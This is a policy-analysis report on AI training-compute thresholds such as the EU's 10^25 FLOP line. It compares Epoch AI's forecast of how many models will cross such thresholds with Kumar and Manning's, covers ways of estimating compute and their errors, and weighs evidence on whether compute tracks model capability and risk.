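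For the 10^26 threshold, Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models by the start of 2028, and Kumar and Manning's is 81 by the end of that year. Epoch AI's forecast therefore reaches about the same count a year earlier. Its median rises to 235 by the start of 2030. Interpolating to the start of 2029, for comparison with Kumar and Manning's 81, gives about 140 models assuming constant percentage growth, or almost 160 assuming linear growth.

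| | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Total AI compute | Cost of the largest training cluster |
| Historical data | 2017 to 2023 | 2010 to 2024 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2029 | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) | About 140 to 160, by interpolation |
| New models a year within a factor of 10 of the largest run, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | About 7 to 9, working back from 11 in 2030 |

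For the same date, Epoch AI's median is nearly twice Kumar and Manning's and close to the top of their interval. But Epoch AI expects only about half as many models near the frontier. It projects fewer very large models and more medium-sized ones. Oreskes and colleagues warned that errors within a model can cancel out, and differences between two models can also cancel out when people compare only their totals. The two forecasts would give a regulator using a frontier-connected threshold different caseloads, even in a year when their totals above 10^26 matched.

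The forecasts agree that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful in 2025 to many dozens by the end of 2028. One starts with total compute and the other with the largest run, so their agreement is some evidence that the result does not depend on that choice. But it only weakly confirms the predicted growth, because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models. If the database misses many large models or some of its compute estimates are wrong, both forecasts share the error. Both also assume that compute will be divided among large and small models much as it was in the past.

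The people and inputs behind the forecasts overlap too. Dean took his estimate of improvements in chip efficiency from an Epoch AI trend, Kumar and Manning took a growth rate from Dean, and Dean commented on a draft of Epoch AI's report. Epoch AI also knew of the earlier forecast before publishing its own. The second forecast therefore adds less evidence than one from a separate team with separate data would have, though there is nothing improper about such overlap in a small field.

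A third projection shows how differently modellers can judge the uncertainty in the same data. Erben and colleagues, one of whom had commented on Epoch AI's draft, used its data to estimate how many models would exceed 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their results ranged from 25 to 2,007. Kumar and Manning's interval is for the same threshold more than two years later, yet its upper end is only three times its lower end. Forecasts usually become less certain further into the future, so the difference must come mainly from the methods. An interval covers only the uncertainty the modellers included, and a narrow one may mean they held more of their assumptions fixed.

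### Notable models and legally covered models

Leaving out obscure models can lower a forecast substantially. When Epoch AI published its forecast, at least 324 existing models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 met its criteria for notability, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Its projections cover only the last group, so the real number of models above 10^23 FLOP was almost four times as high.

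The gap between the number of notable models and the number of all models is much smaller near the frontier, where a model's cost or performance usually makes it notable. In May 2025, 10^23 FLOP was more than three orders of magnitude below the largest training run. By 2030, the same could be true of 10^26. Even if training compute grew only 3.4-fold a year from the 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example, the largest run at the start of 2030 would use about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP. If the ratio of all models to notable models above 10^26 were then the same as it was above 10^23 in May 2025, Epoch AI's median of 235 notable models would correspond to about 900 models in all. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would fall that far below the largest run sooner.

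Epoch AI and the EU guidelines also count models differently. Epoch AI counts a new training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under the EU guidelines, as Epoch AI describes them, a modified model counts as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Few modifications have been that large, but Dean expected later training to take 60 per cent of the leading company's training compute in 2026, up from 40 per cent in 2024. If he is right, the forecasts could leave out a growing number of models that the EU guidelines treat as distinct.

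Other differences make the legal count smaller. The EU's rules apply only to general-purpose models. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, according to a commentator's summary of the guidelines quoted by PPC Land, a trade news site. The forecasts could therefore include a notable transcription model that has none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

Timing also affects the comparison. Epoch AI can add a model to its database only after the public learns of it, whereas a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. That may be before training starts, so the Commission could know about some models months before the public does, and about others that developers never release.

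According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, developers of the most advanced models have had to send these notifications since August 2025. The Commission can therefore compare the models it knows about with Epoch AI's list for the same date and estimate the ratio of covered models to notable ones. It would need to repeat the comparison regularly, because the ratio is likely to rise as the 10^25 threshold falls further below the frontier.

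## Checks on the inputs and outcomes of the count forecasts

Errors in Epoch AI's estimates of the compute past models used affect both forecasts and distort any later comparison with what happened. The estimates are good when developers publish training details, but few developers of the largest models still do.

### Calculating compute from hardware or data

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

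C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds and H is the peak speed of one chip. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. That chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent utilisation:

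2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50 per cent, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. The answer also depends on the number format, because an H100 chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. An outsider who guesses the wrong format will be wrong by a factor of two.

The other method needs no information about chips. When a language model processes one token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For P parameters and D tokens of training data, the total is therefore:

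C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The compute estimate must then count only these active parameters, so an outsider who knows only the model's full size will overestimate the compute.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because it then does not have to guess utilisation. Erben and colleagues point out that the hardware method captures all the computation on the chips, however unusual the training technique. But the method cannot separate the operations that a legal definition includes from those it excludes.

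Analysts can sometimes check one method against the other. Epoch AI estimated from parameters and data that Llama 3.1-405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained it on 16,384 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about 68 days, which is within the two to four months that training a leading model usually takes.

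GPT-4's training compute is harder to check because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its hardware. According to second-hand reports, it was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, and Epoch AI treats about 100 days as a typical training time for similar models. At 31 per cent utilisation, these figures give Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues give a utilisation range of 20 to 60 per cent, which produces estimates from 1.3 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reports are right, GPT-4 was therefore probably above the EU threshold of 10^25. But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figures, and GPT-4 was also the European Commission's main example when it explained why it chose that threshold.

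### Working backwards from test scores

Outsiders have no usable hardware or data figures for many leading models. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of recent reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute.

When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores instead, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute matching the new model's score on each curve and takes the median across the tests. To measure the error, it left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. In one trial it left out the whole Llama-3 family.

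| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
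| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. If an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 is wrong by the average amount, the true figure is either 6.8 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^25, and only the higher one exceeds the EU threshold. For example, the estimate based on test scores for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25, but the model's true compute was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

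The method also placed the middle Llama-3 model on the wrong side of the threshold. Both errors put a model above 10^25 when it was just below. Seven estimates from five trials are too few to prove that the method tends to overestimate compute, but there is a good reason to expect it to. Training methods improve, so a newer model needs less compute to reach the same score, and comparing it with older models leads to an overestimate of the compute it used.

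Epoch AI limited this problem by fitting its curves only to relatively efficient models. It did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models in the comparison, or for reasoning models, which gain part of their score from extra computation while answering. The method is therefore least useful for the newest models, which are the ones a regulator most needs to classify.

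### Estimates too close to the threshold

The European Commission can expect more of developers because they have the real figures. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer use any method, provided that it documents its assumptions and that, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The margin allows for practical difficulties, such as having to estimate the total before training ends.

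Outsiders' estimates of training compute have much larger errors. Epoch AI grades the records in its database as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", and each grade corresponds to a 90 per cent interval. The wider the interval, the more models could fall on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

| Kind of estimate | Error | Estimates that could be on either side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own, under the guidelines | 30 per cent | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
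| Epoch AI's, from test scores | Factor of 2.2 on average | 4.5 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's "Confident" | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's "Likely" | Factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's "Speculative" | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

An outsider could not reproduce the legal compute figure even with perfect information about the main training run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The developer need not count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to teach the new one. Only the developer knows these amounts. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure, whereas the EU includes it, so the two figures can differ even when both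 are correct.

### The 33 models above 10^25

Such errors can change the count in Epoch AI's list of models above the EU threshold. Epoch AI compiled the list by reviewing releases from companies with enough chips for a large run, the top of public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. It graded 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative.

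Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. For example, Epoch AI included OpenAI's video generator Sora because it outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, whose compute was slightly below 10^25, and because OpenAI had more computing resources. This is a reasonable inference about one model, but it can't establish how far Sora is above the threshold.

If the three grades on the list correspond to the three intervals in Epoch AI's guide, only Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 would have a 90 per cent interval entirely above 10^25. Grok-2 would be right at the edge, and Behemoth was still in training. All 14 low-precision estimates are below 10^26, so a tenfold error could put any of those models under the threshold. But the grades may not correspond exactly, because GPT-4's estimate is low-precision on the list and an example of a speculative estimate in the guide.

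A model with an estimate above 10^25 is still more likely than not to exceed the threshold, so the true count is probably higher than three or four. If errors in the low-precision estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90 per cent of them within a factor of ten, GPT-4 has about a 70 per cent chance of exceeding 10^25. Adding up the chances for all 14 low-precision models gives an expected 10 above the threshold.

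Errors in the other direction partly offset this, because some of the 22 models that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out probably belong on the list. Including all 22 would raise the total to 55, while counting only the high-precision estimates would lower it to 9. Neither extreme is likely. The count of 33 is a sensible central estimate, but a forecaster who treats it as exact will be too confident in any conclusions drawn from it.

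The list stops at about mid-2025, so it leaves out Grok 4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer version. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), anyone can download its wider database, which it updates daily. An analyst could use it to produce a more recent count, but would face the same gaps wherever developers kept their figures private.

### Retrodictions

Kumar and Manning ran their model on 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every observed count. But they had taken the ranges for the model's parameters from only about six data points in overlapping years, so the outcomes used to test the model had already shaped it.

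Four years are also too few to check the width of the intervals. If the years were independent, intervals that contain the true count only 70 per cent of the time would still contain it in all four years about one time in four. But a high count one year makes a high count the next year more likely, so four years provide even less evidence than this calculation suggests.

Kumar and Manning predicted 23 models for 2024 and 24 were found, but they had fixed the size of the largest model in advance, which made the prediction much easier. If the largest run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 15 per cent of all training compute, the simplified formula from the previous section gives about 11 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the assumed size of the largest run raises the result to 15, and halving it lowers the result to 6. The close match in 2024 is therefore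 some evidence that Kumar and Manning divide compute among smaller models correctly, but no evidence that they can predict how fast the largest run will grow.

Epoch AI's back-test was stricter in this respect. Epoch fitted a trend using only data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024, then did the same with data up to 2019. Across the four highest compute thresholds, the two-year prediction was wrong by 5 models on average and the five-year prediction by 8.5. The five-year test is more informative because it shows that a simple trend stayed roughly accurate through a major change in the field. Its data end before GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed what very large language models could do.

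An error of 8.5 models may be large or small depending on the true count. In 2023, Epoch AI's database contained only 44 notable models with known compute at any scale, and far fewer above the highest thresholds. An error of 8.5 would hardly matter against a forecast of 235 models in 2030, but it would be serious for a regulator expecting 10. Errors in 2030 will probably be larger, since there will be more models to count.

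The back-test also left out much of the method behind the published forecast. It extended the average trend in training compute instead of calculating it from investment and the distribution of compute, so it provides no direct evidence about the investment scenarios. Both tests used predictions for 2024, so anything unusual about that year affected both results.

The test also uses a database that has changed since the cutoff dates. Epoch AI found that the yearly number of notable models starts to fall earlier in a year-old copy than in the current version, because many models are added late. One way for a model to qualify as notable is to collect 1,000 citations, which can take years. A forecaster in 2022 would have known of fewer models from 2021 and 2022 and might have drawn a flatter trend. Running the test on the database as it stood at each cutoff would show how much this affects the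 results.

### Forecasts against outcomes in 2025 and 2026

In its median scenario, Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its list from mid-2025 contains two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, is fairly secure. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. A later Epoch AI summary adds Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26.

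The count by the summer of 2025 is therefore two fairly certain models and one doubtful one. No comparable count has been published for the end of the year, and developers have disclosed too little about their later models for anyone to score the forecast of 10. The forecast for the start of 2027 is not yet due, but it will be hard to score for the same reason unless developers disclose more.

Even a complete count from Epoch AI's database could mislead, because the forecast covers only notable models with a known compute figure. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable models that involved a new training run had one. If developers disclose less, that share will fall and the forecast will seem too high, even if they train as many large models as predicted. An analyst could also count notable models without a figure, but would then have to guess which of them exceeded 10^26.

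The forecasts of how many models each year fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run are also hard to score. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 a year, and Epoch AI's median scenario gives about 7 to 9. In early 2025 the largest run was Grok-3, which put the cutoff at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list has four models released in roughly the first half of that year with estimates above the cutoff: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another five from the same period have no compute estimate. Over a full year, this pace would produce between 8 and 18 models, depending on how many of those five exceeded the cutoff, and that range overlaps with both forecasts.

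The size of the largest run may also be hard to check, although it concerns only one model. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, even though it put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's forecast inputs put the largest run at about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025. At the two annual growth rates implied by its median scenario, 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold, the largest run would have reached between 2.8 × 10^27 and 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, more than five times the figure for Grok 4.

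Developers may have done runs of that size without publishing the details, leaving the sentence in the summary out of date, or the growth of the largest run may have slowed. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 and took 15 per cent of training compute, the simplified formula would give about 11 new models a year above 10^26, compared with 22 for a largest run of 2.8 × 10^27. The total would also rise in a straight line, whereas both forecasts show it accelerating.

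### Why GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5

Two OpenAI models give the strongest reason to take a slowdown seriously. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, so Epoch AI inferred this from how the company appears to have spent its compute.

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, they train it to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason through problems. Post-training used to take a tiny part of the total training compute. In an example from Erben and colleagues, one post-training technique applied to Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while training the original model had taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

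According to Epoch AI, once models were being trained to reason, OpenAI found that it could improve them more cheaply by expanding post-training than by expanding pre-training further. It therefore seems to have built GPT-5 on a smaller base model than GPT-4.5 and spent more on post-training. But expanding post-training takes new practice problems and many experiments. With competitors releasing models every few months, OpenAI probably did not have time to expand it enough to make up for the smaller pre-training run.

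If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, better performance no longer shows that a developer used more compute. This weakens the compute estimates as well as the forecasts. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 must have used at least as much compute as its predecessor because it performed better. The same reasoning would have implied that GPT-5 used at least as much compute as GPT-4.5. The comparison between those two models is also uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred its estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 from test scores.

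If a developer shrinks its largest training run, the effect on the count forecasts depends on where the saved compute goes. Suppose the largest run would be ten times a threshold and use 15 per cent of total training compute, which gives about 15 new models a year above the threshold. If the developer halves that run and others use the saved compute to train more models, the count rises to about 21. If the saved compute goes to research experiments or serving users instead, and the rest of the industry does the same, total training compute also halves and the count falls to about 11. A regulator cannot determine which of these will happen by extrapolating from past training runs.

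One company's decision does not end an industry trend, and xAI's training run for Grok 4 was larger than any earlier known run. Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary, because OpenAI was acquiring many more chips and could eventually expand both phases of training. On that view, GPT-5 delays growth in the largest runs, and the forecasts for 2030 could still be about right. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are more vulnerable to such delays, because the number of models above 10^26 in those years depends mainly on a few companies' decisions about their largest runs.

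## Statistical evidence on whether training compute tracks capability and risk

A compute threshold assumes that models with more training compute are generally more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Researchers have tested the first assumption on hundreds of models. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. If so, ranking OpenAI's models by compute would place GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 even though GPT-5 is more capable, but one case does not show how often this happens. The evidence for the second assumption is much thinner, and most of it compares danger with capability without considering training compute.

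### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler base the link between compute and capability on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error fell fairly predictably as compute grew in past training runs. Lower error does not always mean better performance, however. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, although further scaling reversed some of those results. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly, partly because many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right.

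Heim and Koessler claim only that compute is a better first filter than the alternatives, not that it is the best measure of danger. Capability tests are more closely tied to risk, but they come later, developers can choose the ones that suit them, and a poor result does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Regulators can count a model's users only after its release. Other regulation also starts with a simple screen. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

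A first filter can work with a fairly loose correlation, provided that few dangerous models fall below it.

### How well compute predicts test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Developers had released the models between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers fitted this equation:

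ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and a is a constant. The next two terms account for the release date and the company, and the residual is the variation left unexplained. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

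Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among 122 models from ten major developers. The equation as a whole left 47 per cent of the variation unexplained in the full sample and 36 per cent among the major developers. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score.

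The 32 per cent figure probably understates how well compute predicts the scores of newly trained models. Many entries in the sample are variants that other people made by fine-tuning an existing model. The researchers usually gave each variant the original's training-data figure, so compute cannot explain why two variants of the same model score differently.

The relationship looked much stronger at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. They compared Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer in their last, and estimated that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. That implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, some 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. For large proprietary models, they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and describe those estimates as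 very uncertain.

With Epoch AI's figure, compute would have grown only about 80-fold, which would account for about 60 per cent of the improvement under the same equation. The published figures account for more than 100 per cent. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, compute was still the largest source of progress at the frontier. That conclusion is therefore more secure than the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent.

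Their results also suggest that compute predicts performance less well among larger models, which are the ones thresholds are supposed to sort. In the smaller half of the major developers' models, ten times more compute tripled the odds of a correct answer, while in the larger half it multiplied them by only 1.6. However, each half contains just 61 models, and errors in the compute estimates would make the relationship look weaker among the largest ones.

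A second study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), measured capability without using compute. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 rates 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09, Grok 4 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The first three are in the same order on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, but GPT-5, which rates highest, does not have the highest compute estimate. GPT-4.5's position is weak evidence that compute tracks capability, because Epoch AI estimated that model's compute from test scores.

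A single scale also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall ratings predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A model could be unremarkable overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker (2024) gives the most detailed criticism of the proxy in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluding that thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer, at the time. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers, so the two papers should count as one case. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, but it is unclear which policy would benefit it. A developer below the threshold escapes the extra duties,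 and might face more of them if regulators tested every model instead.

Hooker's best-known objection is that small models now outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years.

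These comparisons use parameter counts, whereas the laws use compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as training a 176-billion-parameter one if the smaller model is trained on 22 times as much data. But the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found remains after controlling for compute, so Hooker's point still holds. Transformer counters that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description in 2024, though GPT-5 may be an exception.

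Hooker also argues that better data and post-training can substitute for compute. Developers can remove duplicates and poor material from the training data, teach a model to follow instructions, or let it use search engines and other tools. Heim and Koessler accept that such methods improve models, but reply that a developer who already uses them would still lose capability by cutting compute. They therefore regard better methods as ordinary progress, not a way of evading the law. This answers the worry about evasion well, but a model that falls below the threshold through ordinary progress is just as capable as one whose developer kept it there deliberately.

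Another objection is that scaling laws describe a model's error in predicting text and, as Hooker finds, work much less well for particular abilities. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have developed erratically. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, and policymakers want to extrapolate them a long way. Heim and Koessler instead treat this uncertainty as a reason for regulators to look at the largest models first, since nobody can predict what those models will do. Their argument supports examining models near the frontier, but Hooker is right that it cannot justify an exact compute threshold.

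### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance developers get from a given amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts its growth at about threefold a year.

If efficiency grows threefold a year, it grows 27-fold in three years, and the compute needed to match what 10^25 FLOP achieves today falls to:

10^25 / 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

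At sixfold a year, the same calculation gives:

10^25 / 6^3 = 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

To keep the threshold at a constant level of capability, a regulator would have to lower it to one of these figures. The second is below 10^23, which hundreds of models had passed by 2025. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency as the upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, because society may meanwhile get better at coping with models of a given capability.

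The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including the first three in the table. The fourth is the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found between their first and last periods, converted to a yearly rate using the midpoints of the two periods.

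| What researchers measured | Growth a year | Interval | Compute that would match today's 10^25 in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Training of image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| MMLU-Pro scores, 2022 to 2025 | 3.5-fold | None | 2.4 × 10^23 |

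Ho and colleagues say their efficiency estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The central figures in the table are close together, but the intervals are wide. If efficiency improved 1.8-fold a year, the three-year figure would be 1.7 × 10^24, and if it improved 6.3-fold a year, the figure would be 4 × 10^22.

A yearly rate also makes progress look steadier than it has been. In the coefficients Mertens and colleagues published, the whole 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among the major developers the gain was about 2.2-fold, too small to distinguish from no gain in a sample of that size.

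*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which language models use today. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gain also depended on the amount of training compute. An earlier study had estimated ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but at 10^16 FLOP it might have been only 20-fold.

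Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, while Hooker warns that a new design could make any threshold irrelevant. The history of the Transformer supports Hooker's view but does not indicate when the next such change will come. A forecast that assumes threefold growth every year could be too high for several years and then suddenly far too low.

One proposed remedy is to regulate effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise against it for now, because researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use for the adjustment, and outsiders would need confidential information to check the result.

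### Distillation and computation at the time of use

In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". According to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher after less than 10^25 FLOP of training. The EU's guidelines would not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Fenwick doubts this would work as a loophole, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify models by benchmarks and other evidence.

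Distillation weakens a threshold less if regulators use it only to spot new abilities. Someone must first train the teacher model, and that training run may well cross the threshold. The threshold would then catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss the distilled copies, which take less compute to train. Transformer leaves open whether regulators should lower thresholds later, as smaller models gain the same abilities.

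Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computation each time it runs. The model can work through a problem at length, or it can produce many answers, and a program picks the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these methods can greatly change a model's risks without adding training compute.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold. They suggest setting the threshold with improved models in mind and adding a safety margin of about one order of magnitude. They think these improvements raise the performance of all models but seldom let a small model overtake one trained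 with far more compute, and that some work better on larger models. They wrote this in 2024, before developers had greatly expanded post-training.

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) defended training compute as a proxy after reasoning models had become common. It argued that for any fixed amount of computation at the time of use, a model with more training compute tends to perform better. That is plausible, but the report offered no data for it, and computation at the time of use varies in practice. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they could not measure the extra computation these models use when they run. With these models included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it was still the largest factor.

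Developers can trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce the compute needed per run by a factor of ten. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a developer could train a model with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times as much compute per run. This would rarely be worthwhile for a company with millions of users, but it might be for a group that needed only a few answers, and that group's model would be below the American threshold.

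### From capability to danger

Cohere's second objection is that capability is not the same as risk. A threshold treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Hooker accepts that some harms grow with scale, since larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more of the rare data that could expose private information. But these trends appear far below 10^25, so they don't support setting the threshold there.

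Heim and Koessler largely agree. They note that risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and they would address discrimination, privacy and copyright through rules that don't depend on compute. Their claim is therefore limited to large-scale harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The evidence is better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites research in which the success rate on simulated attacks rose steadily with the logarithm of model capability. For biological weapons, the same paper finds that models help a great deal with information and substantially with design, but that their help with the whole process is "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic", so a more capable model does not always help more. The most relevant evidence comes from trials of how much a model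 helps experts, but only Anthropic has run them, and other researchers cannot repeat them independently.

The assumption that training compute tracks capability and risk fits specialised biological models worst. Heim and Koessler note that these models need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. Hooker reports that one of them, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the executive order's biological threshold sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. The threshold would probably not have covered Galactica, a language model that could also work with biological sequences, because its developers had not trained it mainly on such data.

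Scores on dangerous-capability tests are also only indirect measures of danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses a benchmark that researchers use to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. A lower score does not prove that the knowledge is gone, and scores can be too high if the training data contained similar questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' capability and safety scores in biology and found that the most capable models were often less safe, but it recorded the number of parameters, not training compute.

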